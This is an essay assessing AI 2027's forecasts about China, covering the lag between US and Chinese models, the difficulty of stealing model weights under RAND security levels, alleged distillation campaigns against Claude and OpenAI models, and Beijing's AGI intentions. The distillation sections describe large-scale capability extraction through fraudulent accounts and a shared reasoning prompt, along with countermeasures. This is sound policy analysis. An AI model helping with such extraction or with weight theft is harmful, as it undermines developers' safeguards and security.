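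Both American and Chinese companies have models before they release them. When DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI had already announced results for o3, a considerably stronger model than o1 that the public couldn't yet use, so comparing R1 with o1 understated OpenAI's lead. DeepSeek had also used an early member of the R1 family to teach V3 to reason, so it had a reasoning model at least a month before the public did. But it is hard to see why a Chinese company that publishes its weights to win users would usually wait longer to release a model than an American company that worries about dangerous capabilities or wants a head start in research. China's lag in internal models in 2026 was probably at least as long as its lag in released models, which would make AI 2027 slightly generous to China on this point.

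The difference could grow if American companies stopped releasing their best models, as OpenBrain does in AI 2027. Chinese companies could then no longer train on those models' answers, so the internal lag might lengthen, and outsiders would be unable to measure it.

Even an accurate estimate of the lag between internal models would not account for how many copies each company can run. DeepSeek's best reasoning model of 2025 needed more than three times as many tokens as Gemini to reach the same programming rating. The extra tokens don't affect a test score, but when a company uses thousands of copies for research, a model that needs three times as many tokens does a third as much work on the same chips, unless each token takes less compute. V4's efficiency gains reduce this disadvantage, and CAISI found that V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five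 of seven tests. But GPT-5.4 mini is a small, cheap model, and the American companies would be using their best ones.

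## Theft of model weights

Chinese companies have stayed within about eight months of the American leaders, and nobody has shown that they stole a model to do it. In AI 2027, staying that close is no longer enough once AI begins to speed up research. Spies already give DeepCent a steady supply of OpenBrain's algorithmic secrets, but OpenBrain's models help it find new methods faster than DeepCent can. Stealing the weights would let China use those models to find new methods itself, and even an early version of Agent-1 would make Chinese research almost 50% faster.

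The theft also saves China a long training run. Suppose Agent-2, the model China steals, took 10²⁸ operations to train, the most that OpenBrain's new data centres could put into one model. At the time of the theft, the Centralized Development Zone has the equivalent of 2 million H100s. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in training, and large runs achieve perhaps 40% of that, so the whole zone would need almost five months to train such a model. China can instead spend those months running copies of Agent-2 and testing ideas.

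### How hard the theft would be

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, bases its estimates on RAND's five security levels. Each level corresponds to the strongest attacker a company could withstand.

| Level | Attacker | Budget | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur hackers | Up to $1,000 | Several days |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 | Several weeks |
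| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Up to $1 million | About 10 people for several months |
| 4 | Intelligence agencies on a standard operation | Up to $10 million | About 100 people for a year |
| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | Up to $1 billion | About 1,000 people for several years |

Dean defined a company as reaching a security level when it has a 95% chance of stopping the kind of attacker that level is meant to stop from stealing its best model's weights within two months. He put OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2 in December 2024, partly because about 1,000 employees worked with the weights, and thought Google might be at level 3. He expected the leading American companies to reach level 3 in 2026 and level 4 after the theft in early 2027. He thought level 5 would take until about the end of 2027, even with the government treating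 it as a top priority.

In February 2027, a company rated at security level 3 faces an attacker rated at level 5, so it's unsurprising that the theft succeeds. It's harder to predict whether China would take the risk.

Dean also drew on anonymous polls of security professionals at workshops on AI security. Respondents largely agreed that a state would steal a leading American model before 2030, and that companies would probably need government help to reach level 5. The polls support the idea that a theft will happen, but not that it will happen in February 2027 or that China will be the thief. People who attend such workshops may worry more about theft than other security specialists do.

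Much of the danger comes from insiders. Dean assumes that about 0.5% of the employees with access to important research leak it to China, rising to 1% in 2026. He expects 2,000 employees to have such access that year, so about 20 would be leakers. OpenBrain later limits access to 200 people, but if each had an independent 1% chance of working for China, the chance of at least one spy would still be 87%, or 63% if each had a 0.5% chance.

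The 0.5% comes from the number of spies among the thousand most important people in the Manhattan Project. That is a doubtful guide to OpenBrain, because the best-known Manhattan Project spies helped the Soviet Union out of conviction, while many of the spies in AI 2027 act under coercion.

Secrets are even harder to protect than weights. Dean estimates that a thief could get important new methods by taking only about a kilobyte of text a month, roughly a long paragraph, while stealing the weights would mean taking two terabytes a month. He calls this a difference of about a million times, but his figures give two billion. An employee can remember a paragraph, and Dean thought that even a fairly amateurish attempt to steal secrets might have worked in 2025.

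Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, found the same weakness. The experts they consulted for RAND considered threats involving people, such as spying and careless talk, highly feasible for attackers at every level. The main defence is to divide the work so that few employees know the whole method. Against more capable attackers, this means restricting researchers' travel and conversations, which would slow the research the company is trying to protect.

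### Why China succeeds only once

OpenBrain notices the theft, and the White House adds military and intelligence staff to its security team. The next model, Agent-3, is about three times as large as Agent-2, and OpenBrain closes many of the fast connections out of its data centres. According to a footnote in the scenario, copying the new model would take more than three months, and American intelligence expects to notice if China prepares to try. OpenBrain builds only a few major models in 2027, and each is out of date within months, so such a slow theft would have few chances to obtain a current model.

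The models' size may not protect them from theft for long, though. Dean expects the leading models to shrink after early 2027 as research makes them more efficient, and smaller files take less time to copy. A second theft therefore seems more plausible than the scenario suggests.

### What the stolen model is worth

The theft gives DeepCent a single jump forward, after which it falls behind again. A company that started level with a rival but advanced at half its speed, as DeepCent does, would be six months behind after a year. DeepCent's lag in months grows more slowly than this because OpenBrain is accelerating. One theft can keep a race close if the race lasts about a year, as it does in AI 2027, but it would matter much less in a five-year race.

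The stolen copy also becomes outdated, because OpenBrain updates Agent-2 every day while DeepCent has only the version from the morning of the theft and must improve it with its own staff and chips. R1 is good evidence that Chinese engineers have the skill to do this, but it is more doubtful that their chips are adequate. DeepCent takes about a month to get the model running efficiently, which seems short given the problems Epoch AI found with the programming tools for Chinese chips.

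### Five ways to follow another company

A company that is behind can learn from the leader in several ways, and stealing the weights saves the most work.

| Method | What the follower gets | What it still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing weights | A finished model | Find the chips to run it and learn to improve it |
| Stealing secrets | Methods, plans and code | Train its own model |
| Distillation | A released model's answers | Build a fairly good model to train on them |
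| Hiring | Skills and remembered methods | Train its own model, with the new employees' help |
| Reading published work | Methods, and sometimes weights, that rivals can use too | Train a model or adapt one |

China has not been publicly shown to have stolen the weights of a leading American model. *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*, an April 2026 report by the House Select Committee on China, lists four main findings, which concern chip-making equipment, lawful chip purchases, chip smuggling, and the use of fraud to extract abilities from American models. None concerns stolen weights, although such a theft would have been the report's most dramatic finding.

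The committee held a hearing the same day, called *China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge*. Its chairman, John Moolenaar, began with chip smuggling and cited a new $2.5 billion case, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Chairman Moolenaar’s Opening Statement* (2026). Dmitri Alperovitch, chair of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, also put chips first and asked Congress to close loopholes in the export controls, Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026) reports.

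The evidence for the theft of secrets is better. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer whose indictment Aschenbrenner cited, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied more than a thousand confidential files while he was involved with Chinese start-ups. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that joins them into supercomputers, so they could have helped someone build a large data centre, but they didn't contain a finished model. The jury didn't have to find that Chinese intelligence had directed him. His case shows how much one employee could take, but it is weak evidence for the organised network of spies in AI 2027.

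Hiring is mostly legal and visible. In 2025 Wu Yonghui, a senior Google researcher, moved to ByteDance to lead its AI research, and Tencent made Yao Shunyu, formerly of OpenAI, its chief AI scientist. Researchers like these bring general skill and a sense of which ideas failed, even if they reveal no secrets. American policy may encourage more of them to leave. Speakers at the April hearing warned that immigration and research policies could hold back American innovation (Quaggin 2026, South China Morning Post).

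Chinese companies also learn a great deal from each other's publications. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, reports that most Chinese AI developers publish both their code and their weights. Z.ai, for example, has adopted DeepSeek's method for processing long texts more efficiently. A new technique can therefore spread through the whole Chinese industry without a state programme to share it, although American companies can use it too.

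### The distillation allegations

OpenAI said in early 2025 that DeepSeek might have improperly distilled its models, and repeated the charge in a February 2026 letter to the House committee. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes parts of the letter in which OpenAI said Chinese developers had moved beyond copying a model's reasoning to more elaborate ways of generating, cleaning and ranking training data.

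In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September, it accused seven companies and gave much higher counts. The table shows the February figures, as broken down in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying*, and the September figures from Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

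| Company | Exchanges alleged in February 2026 | Exchanges alleged in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million (May to July) |
| MiniMax | 13 million | Accused again |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not accused | 3.4 million (June and July) |

According to Anthropic, Alibaba's accounts all used the same instruction to make Claude write out its reasoning, and Alibaba then trained several of its Qwen models on the results. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) explains that the shared instruction allowed Anthropic to attribute the traffic to a single campaign.

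Anthropic says that, besides collecting training data, Moonshot and DeepSeek sent some of their own customers' questions to Claude and passed off the answers as their own models' work. Moonshot sent about 300,000 such questions in ten days. If it had continued at that rate from May to July, these questions would account for about an eighth of its total exchanges with Claude.

Even so, the totals are large enough to matter. DeepSeek made several small models much better at reasoning by training them on about 800,000 examples, most written by R1. Alibaba's alleged total is almost 200 times that. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February report are a much less convincing explanation for a leading model's abilities.

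The American government endorsed the charge on 8 September, when the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The paper accuses six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens, probably with their government's knowledge, and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. Three weeks later OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a wide scale, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

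Some details in the agencies' advisory are hard to accept. It lists 12 American models that DeepSeek supposedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. At least eight of them came out after R1, and one, GPT-5, came out only in August 2025. The agencies may have meant DeepSeek's later updates to the two models, but then the list wouldn't explain the original releases that surprised Americans. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to use.

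The accused companies have said little. *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) reports that, as of February, DeepSeek had not publicly answered OpenAI's allegations. But in 2025 its researchers had told the Nature reviewers of their R1 paper that the model had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, though the web pages used to train its base model contained some AI-generated text. Bénin Web TV (2026) reports that the Chinese government rejected similar accusations in July 2026 as American "hegemonism" and that no court has ruled on the September claims.

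American politicians often describe distillation as theft. In a House Select Committee on China statement about distillation a week after the April hearing, Moolenaar praised a House committee for passing a bill called the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Distilling a model through fraudulent accounts is dishonest and breaks the companies' terms of use, but it doesn't give the copier the model's weights. The bill's name alone might lead a reader to think that the theft of weights in AI 2027 had already happened.

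Sources disagree about how much distillation contributes to China's AI progress. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, told the April hearing that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent, and that Chinese companies' published research contains real innovations that American researchers recognise. The Institute for Progress estimate mentioned earlier, that distillation halves the American lead, gives it a larger role. Both could be right, because a company needs good engineers to turn another model's answers into a competitive model. Either way, the advisory's claim that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development seems too strong.

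### Would China still need to steal a model?

In AI 2027, China deliberately waits until 2027 to steal a better model, so the lack of a known weight theft by late 2026 doesn't count against the scenario. It is also only weak evidence that no theft has happened, since the company might not notice one and the government might keep it secret.

There are good reasons to expect China to attempt a theft. Even a billion-dollar operation would cost about 1% of what the main Chinese cloud companies plan to invest in 2026, and a model that can do AI research would be worth far more than earlier models. Chinese defence researchers already value American AI. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* describes one who used Claude to write about 16 programs for electronic warfare and attacks on air defences, in which the default scenario had targets in Taiwan.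 Anthropic linked the account to research institutions including the Chinese military's Academy of Military Sciences.

But that researcher needed only an account, which is the main reason to think the scenarios overstate China's dependence on stolen weights. In AI 2027, the theft reduces DeepCent's lag by four months, from six to two. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation has already reduced the real lag by about six and a half months. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because four months of AI-driven research would produce more progress than four months in 2026. Still, distillation is cheap and repeatable, and so far it has brought much milder retaliation than the cyberattacks that follow the theft in AI 2027.

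American companies can make distillation harder. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the three agencies advise them to alter the answers they give to suspected copiers or quietly switch them to a weaker model. Anthropic says that Zhipu first tried to extract the hacking abilities of Anthropic's most advanced model, Fable, but found the defences too strong and turned to the older Opus 4.6. The agencies say that Moonshot still obtained a significant amount of Fable data.

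A company can also keep its best model to itself, as OpenBrain does with Agent-2. Stealing the weights would then be much more valuable, because Chinese companies could not copy the model's answers. China's reliance on theft therefore depends largely on what American companies sell. As long as they sell access to models close to their best, Chinese companies can probably stay within several months of them without stealing weights.

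## Whether Beijing is racing for AGI

In AI 2027, Chinese leaders order the theft of a model because they have decided that AGI is worth a confrontation with the United States. Many specialists on Chinese technology policy doubt that China's real leaders have made that decision. They argue that American writers mistakenly attribute Silicon Valley's goal to Beijing.

People who say that China is racing for AGI may mean that its leaders want AGI someday, that they expect it within a few years, or that they are spending heavily to get it before the United States does. A fair amount of evidence suggests that parts of the Chinese state want it someday. That evidence doesn't show urgency, though people often cite it as if it did. AI 2027 depends on a Chinese leader who thinks AGI is near and wants China to get it first, but only from mid-2026.

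### The case that Beijing wants something else

Chan (2026) makes the objection most plainly in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, the published text of his April testimony to Congress. He says Chinese policymakers are not trying to reach AGI but want a general-purpose technology that improves factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. He thinks Chinese companies and officials care more about making models cheap to run, getting people to use them, and putting AI into machines. The robot maker Unitree says it built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and robotics is a priority of both the latest five-year plan and a new $138 billion national venture fund.

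Chan explains this partly by Beijing's priorities and partly by a shortage of chips and money, and the two explanations lead to different forecasts. Alibaba plans to invest about $18 billion a year in AI, roughly a ninth of the average for America's four main cloud companies in 2026. A company with so much less to spend has good reason to work on efficiency, whatever its preferences. To the extent that shortages drive Chinese companies' behaviour, that behaviour is poor evidence of what they would do with more chips.

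Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, makes a similar point in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. She argues that Chinese companies have few advanced chips and little capital, so it wouldn't make sense for them to bet everything on scale. Spreading AI through the economy suits China's strong industrial base and plentiful industry-specific data.

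A government that prefers to spread AI can still be ambitious. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has long argued that countries gain power from a general-purpose technology mainly by spreading it through their economies, and less by inventing it first. China's main economic planning agency seems to see AI similarly. In the Party newspaper People's Daily, it compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Leaders who see AI this way would have little reason to panic if the best American model were a few months ahead.

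### Who tells the story of a race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who works on the risks of advanced AI, goes further and argues that the race began largely as a Western fiction. In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, he writes that Beijing's strategy puts long-term development first, while Silicon Valley is pursuing superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his conclusion that the story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Amadori and colleagues quote a version of the argument in which a race to AGI exists, but mostly between American companies. The AI Futures Project has since moved somewhat towards that view by giving OpenBrain two strong American rivals in its newer scenario.

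Some support for this comes from the history in Transformer's article, whose author wrote a paper on the subject with Ó hÉigeartaigh. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that Altman's claim was a sales pitch. Eight years later, ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* found no such project. In its proposals for the Trump administration's AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used the rivalry to argue for policies including more data centres and looser copyright rules.

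This is good evidence that American companies profit from the idea of a race, and a reason to check what they say about China, but it isn't evidence about China itself. A company can profit from a true claim, and Chinese leaders could have started to want AGI for reasons unrelated to American lobbying. The argument has to be based on what Chinese officials write and do.

### What official texts say about AGI

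ChinaTalk's April 2025 article stages a debate between a Believer and a Skeptic. Much of the debate concerns what the Politburo meant in the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, when it called for the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. China's top leaders had never used the term before. Translators often render it as "artificial general intelligence", but it can equally mean "general-purpose AI", a system that handles many tasks, as ChatGPT does. A couple of months after the Politburo's call, a People's Daily article explained the phrase in this more modest sense and said the technology was still at an early stage.

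The bureaucracy also seems to have read it modestly. When the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology offered funding under this heading, it described projects with data centres of 1,024 chips, half as many as DeepSeek used to train V3. It listed general AI alongside the metaverse and brain-computer interfaces. The Believer replies that the Politburo must have discussed human-level AI in 2023, because everyone was talking about it. That is plausible, but discussing it is much less than starting a national programme.

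| Official text | Date | What it contains on general AI |
|---|---|---|
| New Generation AI Development Plan | 2017 | The goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 |
| Politburo meeting | Spring 2023 | A call to develop it and build an "innovation ecosystem" around it |
| Project guide of the national science fund | January 2025 | Funding for several research routes towards it |
| AI Plus plan | August 2025 | No mention |
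| Fifteenth Five-Year Plan | March 2026 | A promise to "explore development paths" for it |

The AI Plus plan is China's most detailed strategy for AI. Singer, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, describes it in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* as an attempt to build AI into six important sectors and, within about a decade, complete an industrial revolution faster than China adopted the internet. The leadership hopes this will help with a property crisis, an ageing population and weak consumer confidence. The plan also calls for assessments of the risk to jobs, and Singer thinks rapid adoption could put many graduates out of work and threaten social stability. If the Party shares this worry, it has a reason to be wary of AGI, which could replace far more workers.

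AI Plus doesn't mention AGI, but this is limited evidence that Beijing isn't racing to build it. The plan is about using AI in industry, and a government with a strategic AGI programme wouldn't necessarily describe it there. High Capacity, a newsletter on Chinese technology, notes that Xi Jinping didn't mention AGI at a special Politburo session on AI in 2025 either, although he called AI a "strategic technology". This is slightly stronger evidence, since the whole session was about AI.

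The Five-Year Plan is better evidence because it ranks national priorities. Chan reports that it calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American export controls, above all in semiconductors, and compares China's campaign for self-sufficiency in chips to the Manhattan Project. The plan commits only to exploring general AI. So as of March 2026, the Chinese state was writing urgently about chips but not about general AI. The chip campaign is compatible with either view of Beijing's intentions, though, because a country that planned to race for AGI later would want the same chips.

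### The case that the state does want AGI

The strongest dissent comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In *Wuhan's AI Development*, Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) state that China and the United States are racing to build AGI, and that the Chinese government shares this goal with companies such as DeepSeek. They think Americans miss this by looking only for large language models and big clusters of chips, while Beijing supports several routes to AGI at once.

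Hannas and colleagues' main example is Wuhan, where state-backed institutes are trying an approach called embodiment. An embodied system is supposed to learn by acting in the world, or in a close simulation of it, rather than from a fixed body of text as a language model does. Its designers build in values to guide it. In 2021, Huawei and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences announced a general AI platform for the city's industries. A year later, Peking University founded a second institute there to build a "large-scale social simulator", which models how individuals and groups behave and is meant to help officials govern the city. Hannas and colleagues expect the system to improve as it takes in data from daily life, and think Beijing will extend it to the rest of the country if it works.

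The paper shows convincingly that state-funded scientists are working on AGI in the ambitious sense. The national science fund's 2025 guide supports that work under several headings. The paper's evidence about the national government's intentions is thinner. The endnote to its sentence about a race cites DeepSeek's description of itself on a website and an earlier CSET report on institutions that do AGI research. Neither shows that the leadership expects AGI soon or has decided to try to get it first.

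Wuhan's effort is also much smaller than the one in AI 2027. The city's AI Computing Center, which hosts the best-known of its models, had a capacity of 400 petaflops in September 2024. That equals roughly 400 H100s, while AI 2027's secured zone has the equivalent of 2 million. Even the 30 exaflops that local sources projected for all of Wuhan's computing centres in 2025 would equal only about 30,000. Hannas and colleagues could answer that chips are the wrong measure, since the slogan of the embodiment school is "small data, big tasks". If they are right, China could reach AGI without appearing to race. But that would be very different from AI 2027, in which China follows the American route with fewer chips and a stolen model.

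Both sides cite Zhu Songchun, the chief scientist of the Peking University institute. Hannas and colleagues cite him as a leader of the state's AGI research, while Transformer cites his doubts about ever-larger language models as a sign that China hasn't committed to Silicon Valley's route. Both descriptions of him are accurate. He also runs a state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing, and he has called the AI field "exciting on the surface, but chaotic when it comes to substance".

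The Five-Year Plan's one phrase on general AI, a promise to explore development paths, can also be read both ways. Transformer describes it as cautious and uncommitted. But in 2024 a vice minister of science had already called for exploring general AI by multiple paths, an approach that Hannas and colleagues treat as settled policy. On their reading, the phrase confirms that the state wants AGI and is unsure how to get there. Neither reading suggests much urgency.

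### Founders who name AGI as their aim

The heads of several Chinese AI companies say they want AGI. ChinaTalk quotes DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng as saying "Our destination is AGI" and Moonshot AI's Yang Zhilin as calling it the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as the company's ultimate goal. His reason was that wages make up half of the world's economic output, so AI that could do most human work would create the world's largest industry.

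Chinese AI companies are still interested in AGI. In January 2026 Tsinghua University and Zhipu held a summit in Beijing called AGI-Next, and ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) lists the heads of Zhipu and Moonshot and leading researchers from Alibaba and Tencent among the speakers. Chan grants that some companies talk about AGI, but his claim is about policymakers and the industry as a whole.

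The term "AGI" doesn't always mean much in China. ChinaTalk's *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* describes a bar that used it as a business buzzword and an online community where it suggests Western technology and quick money. According to the article, anyone who asks whether China takes AGI seriously should first define AGI and specify whom they mean by China. Robin Li, who runs Baidu, one of the country's largest technology companies, has said that today's best AI is far from AGI and that nobody knows how to get there.

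Funding was also limited in early 2025. The Bank of China had announced 1 trillion yuan for AI over five years, or about $28 billion a year, but the money also covered robotics, drones, biomanufacturing and new materials. ChinaTalk's Skeptic compares this with Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, with planned spending of $100 billion a year on computing alone. He adds that state banks tend to avoid speculative research.

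The founders' ambitions still make AI 2027's scenario more plausible in one respect. If the leadership did decide to pursue AGI, several capable companies would already want to do the work, so the leadership wouldn't have to persuade engineers or invent a research programme. The main thing these companies would lack is chips.

### A bet on a change of mind

AI 2027 and its critics agree about much of this. AI 2027 also portrays China's leader as having preferred manufacturing and distrusted software companies for years. ChinaTalk's account of Xi's meeting with business leaders in early 2025 fits that portrait quite well. Liang Wenfeng was there, but the best seats went to hardware companies such as Huawei, Xiaomi and BYD. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that AI 2027 predicts a race without endorsing one. They doubted in 2025 that a race had begun,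 and AI 2027 in effect agrees, since its General Secretary doesn't commit to racing until 2026.

Plans and speeches from before mid-2026 can't refute the scenario, but they show how large a change it predicts. Its General Secretary would have to stop treating AI as an economic tool and start treating it as a contest that China could lose within two years, all within months of a Five-Year Plan that promised only to explore AGI.

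China's response to American technology restrictions is a partial precedent for its change of goal in AI 2027. Chan writes that the restrictions on Huawei, chips and chip-making machines, especially those of 2022 and 2023, "sent shockwaves" through the Chinese state and made self-sufficiency in semiconductors a top priority. This shows that Beijing can mobilise quickly in response to an American move. But China had been building up its chip industry since the 1990s and had set ambitious targets in 2014, so the restrictions accelerated an existing policy. They had also done obvious harm to Chinese companies. In AI 2027, the leader adopts a new goal because Party hawks persuade him that American AI is about to become dangerous, which is harder to foresee.

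Some individuals have changed their minds about AGI quickly. Allen Zhu Xiaohu, a well-known Chinese investor, called believers in AGI "delusional" in 2024 and said a year later that DeepSeek was almost making him believe in it. Political leaders have more to lose from such a reversal, and China's leaders also hear from many sceptics. *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, 2025), a Jamestown Foundation article, collects warnings from officials and academics about wasted investment, lost jobs and exaggerated claims. The chief engineer of China's internet regulator said that large models were overhyped and still some way from being useful tools of production. In July 2025, Xi asked whether every province really needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles.

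But Xi's question was about duplication, and a leader who dislikes thirty provinces building the same thing might well prefer one large national project. Fu doesn't rule out such a shift, and concludes that Xi may still press ahead as competition with Washington intensifies, putting rivalry before caution at home. This is roughly what happens in AI 2027.

The critics and AI 2027 also agree that China's choice depends partly on America's. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel forced to race if the American story of a race takes hold. A remark at the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai suggests how this might happen. The White House had just published an AI plan that opened by declaring a race for global dominance. Transformer reports, citing Samm Sacks, an American researcher who was there, that a Chinese participant said it made life very hard for people in China who were arguing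 for safety rules. This is only one remark, but it describes how American rhetoric can strengthen the Party hawks, whom the General Secretary eventually obeys in AI 2027. The scenario leaves this mechanism mostly implicit.

### Chinese readers of AI 2027

To notice if the leadership changes its mind, outsiders could watch for a radical concentration of resources together with a change of tone in public statements, as ChinaTalk suggested. They could also watch how censors treat stories like AI 2027, whose plot includes a coup against the Party.

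A search of Chinese platforms just after the scenario's release in April 2025 found nine items about it: a news article that ran on two large sites, a forum thread, two videos, and five blog or social media posts. Four left out DeepCent and the race with America. The news article reproduced the timeline without its Chinese events, and one video was an excerpt from an interview with Kokotajlo and Alexander that ended before the part about China. The other five items mentioned the rivalry at least briefly, and a blogger who called the scenario science fiction was able to retell nearly all of it, including the theft.

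Chinese readers could also open the original website without special software. The forum thread drew about 155,000 views, and many commenters complained that the scenario was biased against China. Some suspected that it was meant to influence American policy. A writer on Tencent's news site left out the race but kept the line about China waking up to AGI in mid-2026, and joked that China had surely woken up ahead of schedule.

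The researchers who collected these items warn against drawing strong conclusions from the gaps. They couldn't tell whether the writers censored themselves, their editors cut the text, or officials gave instructions. Most of the posts reached few people, and Chinese censors care more about what might mobilise a crowd than about sensitive ideas. The researchers suggest that systematic blocking of foreign AGI forecasts, or a uniform official line on AGI, would be a more meaningful sign that Beijing had begun to treat it as a national security matter. Even that would be ambiguous, since a government might block a story about its own overthrow whatever it thought of AGI. The search also dates from April 2025, so it can't test a forecast about mid-2026.

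### What leaders said and did in 2026

American officials spoke of a race throughout the year. At a discussion in June, Brookings played clips of two of them. The interior secretary, Doug Burgum, said that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race", and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that China was second and trailing substantially. Brookings' summary of the event, *Are the US and China really in an AI race?* (2026), argues that calling it a race oversimplifies the two countries' aims. It also argues that American companies lead in large models and software, while China leads in putting AI into machines.

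Chinese leaders didn't adopt the same language, at least in public. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", and noted that neither side had imposed the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. This is the most recent academic judgement, but the works they cite on China's public behaviour all date from April 2026 or earlier, before the General Secretary's decision in AI 2027. One of them, an NBC report from October 2025 about people in China starting to talk about superintelligence, counts against their judgement.

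In the spring, the American and Chinese governments were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading the American side, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Transformer cites. The prospect of talks was awkward for an administration that also spoke of a race. Bessent had written that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard, and conservatives had just criticised Senator Bernie Sanders for appearing on a panel with two Chinese scientists. In September the two governments announced an AI dialogue.

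The dialogue is poor evidence about whether Beijing is racing. A government that wanted AI mainly for its economy would welcome talks about accidents and misuse, but so would one that was racing and expected to lose. In AI 2027, Beijing seeks arms control in August 2027 because it expects to lose the race. The announcement fits less well with the scenario's portrayal of the United States, where officials mostly prefer to extend their lead and China's approaches fail, although an agreement to talk is much less than a treaty.

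Beijing's limits on imports of Nvidia's H200, meant to favour Chinese chips, are more revealing. AI 2027's General Secretary, who thinks the next two years will decide everything, would surely have taken every H200 he could get. A patient government might reasonably accept slower AI development for a few years in return for a stronger chip industry. If a racing government worried that Washington could cut off its supply, the sensible response would have been to buy as many chips as possible while they were still for sale. Nvidia did stop its shipments in November.

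## Whether China pools its AI development

In AI 2027, Beijing starts to nationalise AI research in mid-2026, and within about a year the country's best researchers work in one collective led by DeepCent. This forecast is separate from whether China's leaders want AGI, because a government could want it badly and still leave the work to rival companies, as Washington does for most of the scenario.

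China would be pooling its AI development if several companies merged their laboratories, rivals shared unpublished code and training data, the state sent most new chips to one project or site, or researchers moved to such a project or site to work together. Much of what Beijing does to AI companies is control or support rather than pooling. It limits what they may sell or where their staff may travel, and it provides money, electricity or customers. A government preparing a merger would probably both control and support the companies involved, but Beijing also does this in industries it has never tried to merge.

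### A crowded industry

*Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), counts more than a dozen Chinese organisations that release powerful open-weight models. They have little in common as businesses. Alibaba is a listed technology group, worth about $380 billion at the time. A hedge fund financed DeepSeek, which had little or no direct help from the state. Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua University and took investment from state bodies as well as from Alibaba and Tencent.

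The field has become more crowded since then. *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* (Osawa, October 2026) reported that three big companies from other parts of the technology industry had started developing their own language models. They appear to be the phone maker Xiaomi, the delivery company Meituan and the game developer miHoyo.

The larger companies also disagree about strategy. According to Fortune China (2026), Alibaba is betting on open models, while ByteDance keeps most of its models closed and relies on well-designed products. ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao, passed 100 million daily users in February 2026. The companies compete for staff as well as customers. Caixin Global's *China's AI Titans Escalate Battle for Control of Digital Gateways* (2025) describes a "massive talent war" in which Tencent planned to add 28,000 technical internships over three years.

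Start-ups pay for this competition partly by selling shares. MiniMax and Zhipu had both listed in Hong Kong by April 2026, and Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* reports that Zhipu planned to list in mainland China too and spend the proceeds on its own AGI research. Beijing could still force listed companies to merge, but it would be strange to let them sell shares to the public shortly before doing so.

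Founders mostly still control the start-ups. WireScreen (2026), a company that traces corporate ownership in China, reports that founders control 81.6% of DeepSeek and 51.8% of Moonshot. Tencent has invested in all five start-ups that WireScreen calls AI tigers, and Alibaba has invested in three, although both also build rival models.

WireScreen traced funds and partnerships back to their investors and found that 18 government bodies together hold 18.1% of Moonshot's Beijing company, though none of them appears on its share register. Their stakes range from 7.4% for the national pension fund to 0.1% for a district office, so they look more like scattered financial support than a way to run the company. Still, the overlapping investors could make a merger easier to negotiate if Beijing wanted one.

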